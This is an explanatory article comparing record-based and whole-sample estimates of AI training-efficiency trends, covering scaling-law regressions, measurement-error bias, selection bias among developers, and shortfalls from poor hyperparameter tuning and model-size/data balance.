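# Estimating AI Efficiency Trends from Record-Setting Models or from All Published Models

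## What an efficiency trend measures and why the choice of models matters

AI developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms and better training data both contribute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, calls this software progress. An efficiency trend is an estimate of how fast the required computation falls.

To estimate an efficiency trend, a researcher needs to know each model's training compute, performance and release date, and must choose which models to include. A whole-sample estimate fits a trend to all models for which data exist. A record-based estimate uses only the models that set a record for efficiency or capability. The two methods can give quite different rates from the same data, which is one of several reasons published estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

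### Compute and performance

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Because C varies so widely between models, it is easier to work with its base-10 logarithm, c, which is 22.8 for this model. A difference of 1 in c is a factor of ten in compute, or one order of magnitude, and a difference of 0.3 is about a factor of two.

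Performance is harder to define. One measure is cross-entropy loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 is as good as a uniform guess among 20 tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models, but all the models have to be tested on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models on one fixed dataset, which the company drew from its own codebase and held out of training.

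Loss also reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) could not use loss to compare the small models they trained on public datasets from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, so they used benchmark scores. A second limitation is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In this later stage of training, models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

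Benchmark scores, typically the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test, can reflect gains from both stages. But each test distinguishes models only within a limited range of capability. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The much later o1 and o3 would probably both score near 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one index to cover a wider range. The researchers fitted a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as a function of capability minus difficulty, passing through 50% where the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) has a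 capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The method treats ability as one-dimensional, which the researchers concede is not true, and some models are better at code and worse at images than their single number suggests.

Two models can show almost no progress on one measure and a lot on another. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

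### Two ways to state a rate

If the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by g orders of magnitude a year, efficiency improves by a factor of 10^g a year. The halving time, in which the compute needed falls by half, is 12 × 0.301 / g months, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A g of 0.5 means a gain of 3.2× a year and a halving time of 7.2 months, and a g of 1 means 10× and 3.6 months. A halving time of eight months corresponds to a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8×, a year.

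At high speeds, the annual factor and the halving time give very different impressions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one result as 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which is about 57×, or a halving time of two months. A rate of 10× a year has a halving time of 3.6 months, so the MIRI factor is nearly six times as large, but its halving time is only 1.6 months shorter.

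Averages should also be taken in orders of magnitude. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists slopes for twelve capability levels. Their mean is 1.48 orders of magnitude a year, or about 30×. Averaging the yearly factors instead gives over 2,500×, almost all of it from one level where the fitted line implied a gain of 30,000× a year.

### Two frontiers

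A model can set a record for efficiency or for capability. The efficiency frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the models that no other model available at a given date matches or beats with less compute. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) formally defines the frontier for accuracy and efficiency as the set of models that no other model dominates, where one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. The capability frontier consists of the models that had the highest performance of any model when they were released, regardless of how much compute they used.

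Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Model A is released in January and scores 60 with 10^25 FLOP. Model B is released in July and scores 70 with 10^26 FLOP. Model C is released in December and scores 60 with 10^24.5 FLOP. The capability frontier contains A and B, because each had the highest score when it was released. The efficiency frontier in December contains B and C. C replaces A because it reaches the same score with about a third of the compute.

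B is on both, but its place on the efficiency frontier is little evidence that it was trained efficiently. No other model has reached 70, so none has done it with less compute, however wasteful B's training was. This happens with real models too. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* named Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 as models widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2025) get around the problem with a third ranking. They use families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size to estimate how capability rises with compute, then rank all models by the capability left over once compute is accounted for. A record-holder that relied on brute force can drop out on that ranking.

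The post by MIRI tracks the efficiency frontier separately for each performance level, starting with the first model to reach that level and adding each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The resulting rate measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it.

### One equation for both approaches

Four terms account for a model's training compute:

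c = f(y) − g·t + u + v

Here y is the model's performance and t is its release date, in years from some starting date. Best practice is the least compute a developer could use to reach a given performance with the methods known at a given date. The term f(y) is the best-practice compute at the starting date, in orders of magnitude of FLOP, and g is how many orders of magnitude it falls each year. The shortfall, u, is how much more compute the model used than best practice. It is never negative, because best practice is by definition the minimum. A badly tuned training run or a poor dataset makes it larger.

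The last term, v, is noise, meaning random error in measured performance or compute that can go in either direction. Developers often do not disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Errors in performance matter just as much. On the index of Ho and colleagues, with the average slope they found in three Llama families, overestimating a model's capability by 0.1 units makes it look about 1.8 times as efficient as it is, because that difference in capability corresponds to 1.8 times the compute.

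A pair of models in the same paper shows why u needs its own term. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less training compute, a difference of 0.7 in c. If a month of progress in methods explained the whole difference, methods would be improving by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. If g is 0.5, a month of better methods explains about 0.04 of the 0.7. The rest is shortfall and noise, probably mostly Grok 4's larger shortfall.

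A single g is a simplification, because it implies that better methods reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the factor varies with scale. In one of its comparisons, as Epoch AI recounts it, switching from the older LSTM design to a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) reduced compute by 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and by 26× at 3 × 10^16. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for one technique, which reduces compute by 1.1× in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4× in one of 10^25. So g is best understood as the rate for some range of performance, and an estimate for small models may not hold for large ones.

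Now take all the models that reach one performance level and average their compute at each date. The term f(y) is the same for all of them. If the noise averages out to the same value every year, only two things can move the average: best practice, which pulls it down by g a year, and the average shortfall. So

yearly fall in average compute = g − yearly change in average shortfall

A trend line through all the models also falls by exactly g a year when the average shortfall is constant. The whole-sample estimate then agrees with a record-based one, assuming the record-setters themselves keep a constant distance from best practice. Even if every model in every year used ten times the compute it needed, the line would be one order of magnitude higher but would fall just as fast. The result also holds for models at many performance levels, provided the fitted curve has the right shape for f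 and the shortfall does not vary with performance.

### Nine invented models

Suppose three models reach the same score in each of three years, and the best one each year is exactly at best practice, with no noise. Compute is in log10 FLOP.

| Year | The three models | Best | Median | Mean | Mean shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0, 24.4, 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 24.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 23.5, 24.2, 24.7 | 23.5 | 24.2 | 24.13 | 0.63 |
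| 2 | 23.0, 24.0, 24.6 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 23.87 | 0.87 |
| Change per year | | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| Efficiency gain per year | | 3.2× | 1.6× | 1.8× | |
| Halving time | | 7 months | 18 months | 14 months | |

A least-squares line through all nine points has the same slope as the yearly mean, 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, because each year has the same number of models. The slope for the best model is almost twice as steep. Over five years, efficiency multiplies by about 20 at the mean's rate and by about 300 at the best model's rate.

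The growing shortfall explains the whole difference between the trends. Every group of models improves, even the worst, which goes from 24.8 to 24.6. But best practice improves faster, by 0.50 a year, and the average model falls a further 0.23 behind it each year, so the average improves by only 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27 a year. The middle model's shortfall grows from 0.4 to 1.0, or 0.3 a year, so the median improves by 0.2 a year.

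If the less efficient models catch up instead, the mean falls faster than best practice does. If each year's best model is unchanged but the other two need 23.7 and 23.9 in year 1 and 23.0 each in year 2, the mean goes from 24.4 to 23.7 to 23.0. That is a fall of 0.7 a year, or 5×, although best practice still improves at only 3.2×. The extra 0.2 a year comes from the average shortfall shrinking from 0.4 to zero over the two years. A shortfall cannot go below zero, so once every model has caught up, the mean can fall only as fast as best practice does. The equation sets no such limit on how long the average model can keep falling behind.

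Across the nine models, best practice improves by 3.2× a year, while typical published work improves by 1.6× if typical means the median, or 1.8× if it means the mean. The best-practice rate matters to a government that regulates models above a certain amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than it allows, and the developer closest to best practice will be able to do so first. The typical rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how much compute an ordinary laboratory will need next year.

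With real models, researchers do not observe best practice. They observe c, y and t, usually with error, and have to infer the rest. A whole-sample fall of 0.27 a year fits a g of 0.5 with a growing shortfall as well as it fits a g of 0.27 with a constant shortfall.

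## Fitting a trend through all published models

Researchers make a whole-sample estimate by collecting published results, fitting one equation to all of them, and calculating the rate from its coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022), and Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2024. Both papers estimate a halving time of eight or nine months, or a gain of about 2.6× a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both rates are ratios with the same hard-to-estimate denominator.

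### From published results to a rate

With performance (y), compute (c) and release date (t) recorded for each model, the researcher needs a scaling law, an equation for how performance rises with the resources that go into training. Ordinary scaling laws have no date in them, so the researcher adds a time term. In its simplest form the equation is

y = a + b·c + d·t

Here b is the improvement from ten times as much compute at a fixed date, and d is the improvement from a year of better methods at fixed compute. A standard procedure such as least squares finds the best-fitting values of a, b and d.

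A year of better methods raises performance by d, and cutting compute by d/b orders of magnitude lowers it by the same amount. Developers can therefore match last year's performance with d/b orders of magnitude less compute, so g = d/b. For example, if ten times the compute adds 8 points to a score and a year of better methods adds 4, then g is 0.5, which means the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. A straight line usually fits only if y is a transformed score, such as the logarithm of the loss or the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

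Researchers could avoid the equation by choosing one performance level and tracking how much compute models need to reach it, but the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the level. On ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%. An early design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a recent score, so choosing a high level makes progress look very fast. An equation for all performance levels removes the need to choose one, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

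### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing dataset of 124 ImageNet models. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it, either by multiplying the number of operations in the network by the number of training passes, or by multiplying the training time by the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. They often had to assume that this share was 30%. If a developer achieved 45%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5.

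In the equation, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for the number of training images, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. Each curve has its own time term. In the compute curve, the coefficient on time was 0.159 and the coefficient on the natural logarithm of compute was 0.154. Their ratio, 1.03, implies that compute efficiency grew by a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8, a year, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.1 months.

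The published figure is slightly longer because it comes from bootstrapping. Researchers repeatedly draw a random sample from their dataset, with repeats allowed, and refit the equation to each sample to see how much the answer varies. The mean halving time across the refits was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, equivalent to yearly gains between 1.4× and 10×.

The fit was also fragile, because quite different sets of coefficients matched the data about equally well, and some refits jumped from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with this by adding prior distributions, which pull coefficients towards zero unless the data clearly support other values. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warn against reading this as a finding that progress was steady.

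### Language models

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The measure was perplexity on three standard text collections, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the fit needed. The equation treats the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, separately:

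L = A / (N·e^(pt))^α + B / (D·e^(qt))^β

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. Better methods have the same effect as enlarging the model size N by a factor of e^p a year and the dataset size D by a factor of e^q a year. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) a year.

As before, p and q are each a time coefficient divided by an exponent. For parameters, the coefficient is 0.004 and the exponent is 0.068, so p is 0.06. For data, the coefficient is 0.036 and the exponent is 0.040, so q is 0.90. Together, p and q imply an efficiency gain of 2.6× a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The median halving time over the bootstrap refits was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of 6.3× to 1.8× a year.

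The split between parameters and data is much less reliable than the total. Neither time coefficient differs significantly from zero. In the refits, when one coefficient is high the other is low, so their combined effect varies less than either does alone.

### The samples are already filtered

Neither dataset includes every published model. Erdil and Besiroglu kept only the best models from each paper, up to three. Ho and colleagues used the same limit in their main analysis, which removed roughly another 50 models. When a paper presented ten or more models, they prioritized those with the lowest perplexity, which authors often print in bold. They left out minor variants and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributes).

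Both teams also excluded whole types of model. Erdil and Besiroglu dropped models designed by automated search. They also dropped new implementations of old designs, partly because later software might make these look better than the originals. Ho and colleagues dropped models designed by automated search, compressed models, distilled models (which learn from the outputs of a larger model), and models that look up text in a database or in a cache of recent text.

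Leaving out distilled models changes what the rate means. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so DistilBERT would look more than thirty times as efficient as BERT.

"All published models" roughly means the better results from each paper, for conventional kinds of model. This selection lowers the average shortfall, but the sample is still far from record-based, because a paper whose best model was poor still contributes that model. Selection that stayed constant over time would not change the estimated rate, but if later papers chose their best results from more attempts, selection would remove more shortfall over time and the estimated rate would be too high.

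### How stable the language-model estimate is

Ho and colleagues refitted their data in many ways. The table converts each median halving time into a yearly gain.

| Version | Halving time, months (95% interval) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7× |
| Ten best specifications, pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9× |
| Correlated errors within papers | 8.1 (2.9–13.8) | 2.8× |
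| Adjustment for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0–17.1) | 2.8× |
| Minimum achievable loss added | 8.8 (4.2–18.7) | 2.6× |
| Repeated data counted, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 10.8× |
| Repeated data counted, unknown cases set to one pass | 9.1 (4.8–16.9) | 2.5× |
| Only models near Megatron-LM's performance | 14.9 | 1.7× |
| Only models near GPT-2's performance | 5.9 | 4.1× |
| Only models near Gopher's performance | 6.9 | 3.3× |

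The researchers tested about 90 specifications by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing result. The medians of the ten best specifications agree well, but pooling the ten widens the interval to between 1.6× and about 250× a year.

The version with correlated errors tests whether the cap of three models per paper affects the result. It includes every collected model and allows for models from the same paper tending to be good or bad together. The correlation was about 0.45, which means the 14 models from one paper on Meta's OPT family carry roughly as much information as two unrelated models. The halving time barely changed, so the cap probably matters little.

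Dropping models for another reason changed the estimate much more. In the main analysis, D is the size of the dataset, even if the developer trained on it several times. Ho and colleagues tried counting every repetition, but did not know the number of passes for about 90 models. The median halving time was 3.5 months (almost 11× a year) when they excluded those models, and 9.1 months (2.5× a year) when they included them and assumed a single pass. The intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance, but the median is hardly stable.

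The last three rows come closer to tracking a single performance level. For each reference model, the researchers took models with a similar loss and fitted a line to their compute over time. This needs no compute coefficient, so it avoids the problem of the ratio. The results still differ by a factor of 2.5. Megatron-LM and GPT-2 produced the slowest and the fastest rates, although their loss ranges overlap (2.87 to 3.06 and 2.79 to 2.93). That looks like the effect of a few individual models. Ho and colleagues say they rely on the full equation instead partly because these results depend on the reference model.

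### Why errors in compute matter so much

Return to the simple equation, y = a + b·c + d·t. Suppose average performance improves by h a year and average compute grows by m orders of magnitude a year. Extra compute contributes b·m to the improvement and better methods contribute d, which equals b·g. So h = b·(g + m), and therefore

g = h/b − m

A dataset that covers many years usually gives fairly good estimates of h and m, because both are simple trends over time. The estimate of b is uncertain. If it is too small, the fit attributes too little of the improvement to compute and too much to methods.

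A small error in b causes a larger error in g. Suppose the true value of g is 0.5 and m is 0.6, which is close to the 4.1× yearly growth in compute that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for notable models. If the estimate of b is 10% too low, the estimate of g becomes 1.1/0.9 − 0.6, or 0.62, which is 4.2× a year instead of 3.2×. If the estimate of b is half the true value, the estimate of g becomes 1.6, or 40× a year.

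Errors in compute push b in exactly this direction. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, explains the general statistical effect, known as attenuation bias, for astronomers. Random errors in an input spread the data out horizontally without spreading it vertically, so the fitted line is too flat. On average the slope shrinks to the fraction

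1 / (1 + (error / true spread)²)

of its real value, where both quantities are standard deviations. An error a tenth as large as the true spread lowers the slope by 1%. An error a third as large lowers it by 10%, and an error equal to the spread halves it. More data does not help, since the formula has no sample size in it. Errors in performance are less harmful here, because they scatter the points without tilting the line.

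When the equation includes a time term, the relevant spread is in compute among models of the same date. If that spread is one order of magnitude, compute estimates that are typically off by a factor of two are enough to produce the 10% case. Errors of that size are plausible because many of the compute figures are estimates made by outsiders.

When Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with total compute, the compute exponent fell to 0.004 and the halving time to between one and five months. They rightly rejected this version, which treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens as equal to one with 10^12 of each, and which predicted left-out results far worse than any other version. They don't attribute the tiny exponent to noise in compute, but the result shows how short a halving time can get when the exponent in the denominator is close to zero.

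An estimate from a much larger dataset has the same sensitivity. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a similar equation to 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It used three periods of roughly equal length instead of a steady time trend. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789, and moving from the first period to the last raised it by 0.692. Moving from the first period to the last was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is around 3.5× a year.

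They also ran the regression separately for the larger and smaller models of ten major developers, with 61 models in each group. The compute coefficient was 0.467 for the larger models and 1.096 for the smaller ones. The same formula then gives a gain over the period of about 50× for the larger models and 1.7× for the smaller. The time coefficients differ too, but with the full sample's compute coefficient in the denominator, the gain for the larger models would be only about 10×. One possible reason for the larger models' low compute coefficient is that the compute figures for large proprietary models are rough outside estimates. Test scores may also rise more slowly with compute among large models.

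### Whitfill's objection

Even perfect measurements of compute would leave a problem that Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, raised in August 2025 in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The note starts from the assumption in Ho and colleagues' equation that the quality of methods depends only on the date. This would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

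Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a model's methods are than the average for its date. In the language of shortfalls, a high ε is a low u. To keep the algebra simple he considers only data, as if the number of parameters were unlimited:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

Researchers do not observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. This does not bias the estimates if ε is unrelated to D. But the two may be related, because developers may choose how much data and compute to use after seeing in small experiments how good their methods are.

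If developers with better methods also use more data, their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to data. The estimate of β is then too high, so the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data than others at the same date, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

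The full result shows that selection distorts both halves of the ratio. Let k be the covariance between ln D and ε, divided by the variance in ln D that remains after removing its time trend, and let m now be the yearly growth in ln D. In a large sample,

fitted β = β·(1 + k)
fitted β_year = β_year − β·k·m

A positive k raises the denominator and lowers the numerator, and a negative k does the opposite. The direction of the bias is certain as long as datasets grow over time, more data helps, methods improve, and k is above −1. Noise in compute estimates acts like a negative k, because overestimating a model's compute makes it look like a model with a lot of compute and poor methods.

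Whitfill is unsure whether k is positive or negative. A company with a strong data team may well have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms, which would make k positive. But a company whose methods already give it the best product has less reason to pay for scale. He imagines Anthropic beating xAI with a modest amount of data while xAI tries to catch up by using far more, which would make k negative. Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger could differ between a sample of academic models and a sample of commercial ones.

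To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true rate at 45% a year, generated random values of ε with a chosen correlation to dataset size, and fitted the usual equation, repeating this 1,000 times for each correlation. The average estimate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of +0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. Across the range of correlations, the estimates were too high or too low by a factor of up to about four. Whitfill cautions that the size of these errors depends on how much he let the quality of methods vary.

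Whitfill also argues, more speculatively, that the published estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where researchers vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent β is around 0.37. Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Their estimate of progress divides a time coefficient by β, so if the time coefficient is right and only β is wrong, they overstated progress roughly ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

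That caution is reasonable, because the experimental exponent applies to the loss above a minimum that no amount of training can remove, while the main equation of Ho and colleagues has no such minimum. They attribute the gap to the scale of their models, about 80% of which used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In much of that range, scaling laws with high and low exponents look much the same.

Whitfill's formulas also imply that selection cannot explain the whole gap. For selection to turn a true β of 0.37 into a fitted 0.04, k would have to be −0.89. With the fitted time coefficient of 0.036, the true β_year would then be 0.036 − 0.33m, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster, so the formulas would imply that methods got worse over a period that included the invention of the transformer. The ninefold figure is therefore poor evidence of the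 size of the bias, although the selection problem is real.

### Replies and possible repairs

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, agreed that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is clearly false and called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but it had little effect on the numbers. On updated data, the central estimate is the same, but the 95% interval is 1.5× to 64× a year, far wider than the original 1.8× to 6.3×.

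Ho still believes software progress is several-fold a year, because different methods give fast rates and he doubts this is a coincidence. His best guess is 10× a year. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but many of those methods use data on models whose developers chose their own compute, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost all of them.

One fix is to estimate b within families of models built with the same methods, so that gains from better methods are not attributed to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured performance by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. They divided the yearly growth in time horizon by the slope within families and subtracted the growth in compute, using the formula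 g = h/b − m. The result was 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×.

This is close to the 2024 estimate, much closer than it would be with a ninefold overstatement. But it uses only two model families, covers a later period and includes some gains from later stages of training. The choice of slope mattered more on another dataset. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6× a year with slopes from model families and about 20× with an ordinary regression on all models. If the b fitted to the whole sample were too low, it would produce a gap in that direction.

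Mertens and colleagues instead kept the whole sample and gave each major developer its own constant. If one company always has better methods and more compute than the others, its constant accounts for that advantage. This solves only part of the problem, because just 122 of the 809 models come from the major developers. The other developers are divided into three groups by size, with one constant for each group. Methods also differ within a company. Even after adjustment for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The bias remains if companies tend to use either more or less compute with their better methods.

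Whitfill would prefer an experiment in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, he suggests looking for something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting their methods. A sudden shortage of chips might qualify, if it did not also push developers to find more efficient methods.

### What a large sample buys

A large sample makes the estimate depend less on any one model. In a regression on hundreds of models, an unusual pair such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 hardly changes the fitted trend, and random errors in performance largely average out. Researchers can also leave out individual models or whole papers to see whether the estimate changes.

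The number of models can exaggerate the advantage of a larger sample. The 770 entries in the leaderboard data that Mertens and colleagues used derive from only 211 base models. The study's compute coefficient of 0.789 still has a standard error of 0.192. Changing it by two standard errors in either direction, with the time coefficient held fixed, gives a range of about 4× to 50× around the estimated 7.5× gain. A larger sample can make the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove bias caused by noisy compute figures or by developers choosing their compute to suit their methods.

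The equation also has to describe every model with a few coefficients. It usually assumes a single rate of progress at all scales, so gains that grow with compute can look like gains over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this assumption.

Finally, a whole-sample estimate follows the average of all models, including badly tuned ones. Mertens and colleagues estimated time coefficients of 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for July 2024 to March 2025, both relative to October 2022 to September 2023. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that all the shared progress came early and that published models then stopped getting more efficient. With standard errors of 0.182 and 0.128, some later progress is still quite possible. But even if the true change between the last two periods was zero,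 best practice could have improved while the average model fell further behind it.

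## Why published models fall short of best practice

Models released at about the same time can need very different amounts of compute for the same performance. Some of the excess comes from poor tuning, a bad balance between model size and data, or many passes over a small dataset. Other models are inefficient on purpose, because the developer wanted a small model that is cheap to run or a clean test of one idea. Including such models does little to distort an efficiency trend if the average shortfall from best practice stays the same over time and doesn't depend on how much compute a developer uses.

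### Poor tuning

Before training a model, developers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters). Good values vary with the design, the model size and the dataset, and finding them takes many trial runs.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) measured how much tuning affects results. The paper compared three designs with the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose their settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one model. On Penn Treebank, the tuned LSTM, a design from 1997, reached a perplexity of 59.6 (lower is better) with 10 million parameters. The published result for the recurrent highway network, a much newer design, was 65.4 with 24 million parameters.

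Melis and colleagues' results on WikiText-2 better isolate the effect of tuning. Earlier researchers had usually tuned their models on Penn Treebank and reused the settings on WikiText-2. Melis and colleagues compared reused settings with ones tuned on WikiText-2 itself, using one-layer LSTMs. Tuning on WikiText-2 lowered perplexity from 83.2 to 69.1 for a 10-million-parameter model and from 76.3 to 65.9 for a 24-million-parameter one. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the retuning was equivalent to 1.4 to 1.8 years of progress. At their main estimated rate of progress, that is equivalent to four to six times as much compute. The conversion is rough, because the 10% is an average over many kinds of model. But the effect is far larger than random variation, since retraining with different random seeds changed perplexity by only about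 0.5.

The newer designs gained less from retuning. Melis and colleagues think the inventors of the recurrent highway network had already tuned it carefully. If researchers tune their own designs more carefully than the older methods they compare them with, part of the apparent improvement comes from better tuning.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found this problem in modern language models. An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training, and the standard choice is AdamW. Many papers claimed that their new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, in six combinations of model size and data, they changed one hyperparameter at a time until no change reduced the loss by more than 0.003.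 They then calculated the ratio of the tokens AdamW would need to match each rival's loss to the tokens the rival used. At a fixed model size, this is also the ratio of compute.

No rival optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was only about 1.1×. Much of the claimed speedup came from weak baselines, because several papers had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 paper. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, so that one copied setting had left all these baselines up to 0.3 orders of magnitude less efficient than they could have been.

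Reported training compute normally covers only the final run. If each of the 1,500 trials used as much compute as the final run, including them would raise the total by more than three orders of magnitude. Developers of large models can use less compute by tuning small models and extrapolating the settings. Wen and colleagues predicted AdamW's settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model this way, and the resulting loss was within 0.003 of that from a full search. Tuning this way takes little compute compared with a very large final run, but it saves less for a laboratory whose final run is small.

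Even careful tuning may miss the best settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of SGD, a simple optimizer. Researchers long considered it much worse than Adam for transformers, until a later study found that the gap was small with the right hyperparameters. Researchers measure a model's shortfall against the best settings found so far, so the true shortfall could be larger.

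### The balance between model size and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. The ratio of parameters to data varies by more than five orders of magnitude in the dataset of Ho and colleagues. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 used about 1.7 and Google's PaLM about 1.4, close to the ratio recommended in an influential 2020 OpenAI study. Later researchers traced the OpenAI study's error to its use of small models, its way of counting parameters and a poor choice of learning-rate warm-up.

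Ho and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saved. For each compute budget, they found the loss that the 2020 advice would produce, then the least compute needed to reach the same loss with the Chinchilla split. The saving was 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× at the scale of PaLM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar figure, 3.7× at 2023 compute levels.

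When GPT-3 came out, its split of compute between model size and training data did not fall short of best practice, because nobody knew the better split. The 2022 correction improved best practice itself, so only models that kept the old split afterwards fell short because of it.

A simple scaling law shows how the cost grows. Suppose the loss above its minimum is A/N^α + B/D^α, with α = 0.37, about the experimental value that Whitfill cites for data. If the number of tokens per parameter is too high or too low by a factor r, the compute needed for the same loss rises by a factor of

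[(r^(α/2) + r^(−α/2)) / 2]^(2/α)

| Tokens per parameter off by | Compute needed, relative to the best split | Model size if the ratio is too high, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1× | 61% |
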